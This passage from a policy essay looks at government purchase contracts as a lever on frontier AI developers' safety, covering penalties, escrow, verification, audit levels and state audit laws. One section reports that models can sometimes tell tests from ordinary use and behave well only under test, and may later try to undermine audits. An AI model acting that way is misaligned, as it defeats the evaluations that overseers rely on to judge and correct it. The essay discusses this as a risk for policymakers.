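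Penalties would start small and rise with repeated or more serious violations, because a buyer is more likely to use a small penalty than to exclude a supplier. However, a wealthy developer might accept the deductions and keep ignoring the rule. Penalties that are too harsh also have drawbacks. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards and punishments in a model of a technology race. In the model, punishment can slow down unsafe developers, but under some conditions it reduces innovation through over-regulation. In several scenarios, rewarding safe developers keeps them safe and speeds up development. If the government wants faster progress, this favors paying developers for passing rather than fining them for failing, but people who think AI is already advancing too fast may see the extra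 speed as a disadvantage.

The developer would also have to repay some of the fee if a serious violation came to light later, which guards against a developer that passes by hiding something. But governments are bad at recovering money they have spent, so it would be simpler to keep a fifth of each payment in escrow for two years. With four developers, the escrow account would hold $800 million by the end of that period. That would give each developer a reason to avoid a violation, but it would cover only a tiny part of the damage from a disaster. Insurance could cover more, although insurers might refuse the worst cases.

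The contract would expire after three years, and the government could then replace outdated tests and reconsider which suppliers it needed. But expiry would make the guarantee less secure, and a developer might rush out an impressive model just before the renewal decision. The government could reduce that temptation by renewing on the same terms with every developer that still qualified. It could also let the assessor update the tests each year, within limits stated in the original contract, so that a longer guarantee wouldn't lock in old tests.

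### The problem of verification

Nearly every clause depends on the assessor finding out whether a developer is really taking care, which assessors often cannot do for current AI models.

Even a simple claim such as "this model passed the test" is hard to confirm. The Institute for Progress's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* notes that outsiders often can't be confident that a developer ran the test on the model it is selling and didn't change the model afterwards. To check, an auditor may need access to the model, which is the developer's most valuable secret. The institute compares AI buyers to people who bought used cars before the odometer and had to trust the seller about how far a car had been driven.

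Its solution is a sealed processor attached to each AI chip, which could certify that a particular model had passed a test without revealing anything else about the model. The institute estimates that a three-year research program costing about $30 million could develop the technology far enough for industry to take over. Developers would still have to install the new chips, and a certificate wouldn't show whether the test itself was any good.

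Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is about the best that auditors do today, and it relies heavily on information from the developer. Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and a broader view of the company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Only level 4 audits could rule out serious deception by the company, because auditors would have to prove that nothing important had been left out. That is hard to prove because an employee could switch off a safety feature in moments or carry a model out of the building on a USB stick.

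Auditors could learn more by working inside the company permanently, as inspectors do at large banks and nuclear power plants. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for independent evaluators inside frontier developers, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). This would require the developer to trust the auditors with its secrets and the government to trust that they won't become too friendly with the company.

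Even a thorough assessment can be hard to act on. Suppose an assessor concludes that a developer's models probably pose little risk of catastrophe, but mainly because they aren't capable enough to cause one, not because the developer's safeguards are good. Paying would reward the developer for unconvincing safeguards, while refusing would punish it for a risk that is probably low. A developer that is safe only because its models are limited will also become less safe as they improve.

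The models themselves make testing harder. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 conversations, an assessor who runs 10,000 independent tests has a 37 percent chance of missing it. More tests would help unless the model can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves well only during the test. Researchers have found that models can sometimes do this. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that models were probably at least a few months away from being able to plan sophisticated attempts to undermine an audit, and that auditors would eventually have to prepare for such attempts.

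Under the formula for paying when a model passes a test, a guarantee works only if hasty developers fail much more often than careful ones. A capable model that behaves well only when watched would let a hasty developer pass, so the test may become less reliable as models become more dangerous.

For now, a contract would do better to rely mainly on precautions an assessor can observe. An assessor can check whether a developer protected its models with specified security measures, gave testers full access for eight weeks before release, and delayed the release when the testers found a problem. These precautions don't guarantee a safe model, and a developer could follow them without much conviction, but they take time and money that a developer would save by rushing.

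The fee could also depend on how much the developer lets the assessor see. For example, it could be $300 million a year after a level 1 audit and $500 million after a level 2 audit. Developers would then have a financial reason to make their work easier to check. A separate AMC for verification devices might be more useful than another large order for models, since regulators and parties to private contracts could use the same devices.

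### The limits of a buyer's influence

Frontier developers know more about testing than most officials, so they will help write any specification. OpenAI published a plan for federal regulation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which would address cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control over AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had worked out some parts much more fully than others. The most detailed part was preemption, under which federal law would override state law. OpenAI left much of the work of measuring risk, setting thresholds and creating assessors to the government.

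A company may have good reasons to leave such decisions to public officials, but it will also put more effort into the parts that benefit it. Goussac and Boulanin see a similar risk in military purchasing, where close cooperation can let suppliers shape what the military asks for. To avoid relying only on the developers they plan to pay, officials could publish draft specifications and invite independent researchers and smaller companies to comment.

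Contract size is another limit. The AI contracts of 2025 and 2026 were tiny compared with developers' revenue, and even the $500 million fee in the example would persuade a developer only if the precautions cost it less. At the earlier figure of $2.5 million a day in lost sales, the yearly fee would cover 200 days of delay. If a rival permanently took a large share of the market during the delay, the fee might not cover the losses from even a month of waiting.

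Some developers don't want government customers. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which doesn't make selling to outsiders a priority. Ball's proposal would have little influence on such a company either, because a developer without customers doesn't need protection from lawsuits over what customers do. A data center deal like the one the Institute for Progress proposes might influence it, because the company needs computing power whether or not it sells anything.

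Foreign developers can refuse the conditions and still compete. In an August 2026 letter about the federal review of frontier models, the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) warned that sudden restrictions and an opaque process could lead buyers in the United States and abroad to choose Chinese models. The warning is mainly about unpredictability, and a contract with published tests, a fixed timetable and an independent assessor would worry customers less than an unexplained order to withdraw a model. Such a contract would still slow American developers somewhat, and a government that feared losing to China might relax the tests when a Chinese model caught up.

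### Audits required by law

Unlike a purchase contract, a law can apply to developers that don't sell to the government. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The requirement applies whether or not a developer sells to the state, so a developer can't avoid it by giving up a government contract. A careful developer also doesn't have to worry that a covered rival will save money by skipping the audit.

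Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing rules mostly require developers to have safety policies but set few requirements for their content. An auditor might confirm that a company had fully followed a weak policy. A purchase contract can set more specific requirements, because the government decides what it is willing to buy.

Laws often have small penalties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. A large purchase guarantee could put far more money at stake, but only for companies that want one.

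Safety laws and purchase contracts could support each other. A law could require a basic audit of every large developer, and a contract could pay for a deeper audit or a longer testing period. The government would then be paying for extra precautions instead of paying developers to obey the law. The legal minimum would also limit how far a developer could lower its standards if it lost the contract.

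Americans for Responsible Innovation would go further than Illinois. Under its plan for a federal system, the government would examine every covered developer, and only the government could impose binding penalties. Private auditors could assist the government but not replace it. The group also wants Congress to put the system into law, because a later president could easily reverse an executive order.

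Congress could also override state AI laws without requiring audits of its own. The Illinois audit requirement would then disappear, and a purchase contract might be one of the few ways left to demand an audit. Even if the Illinois law survives, its audits don't begin until 2028. An agency could ask for an audit in its next contract, giving auditors some practice before they have to examine every large developer.
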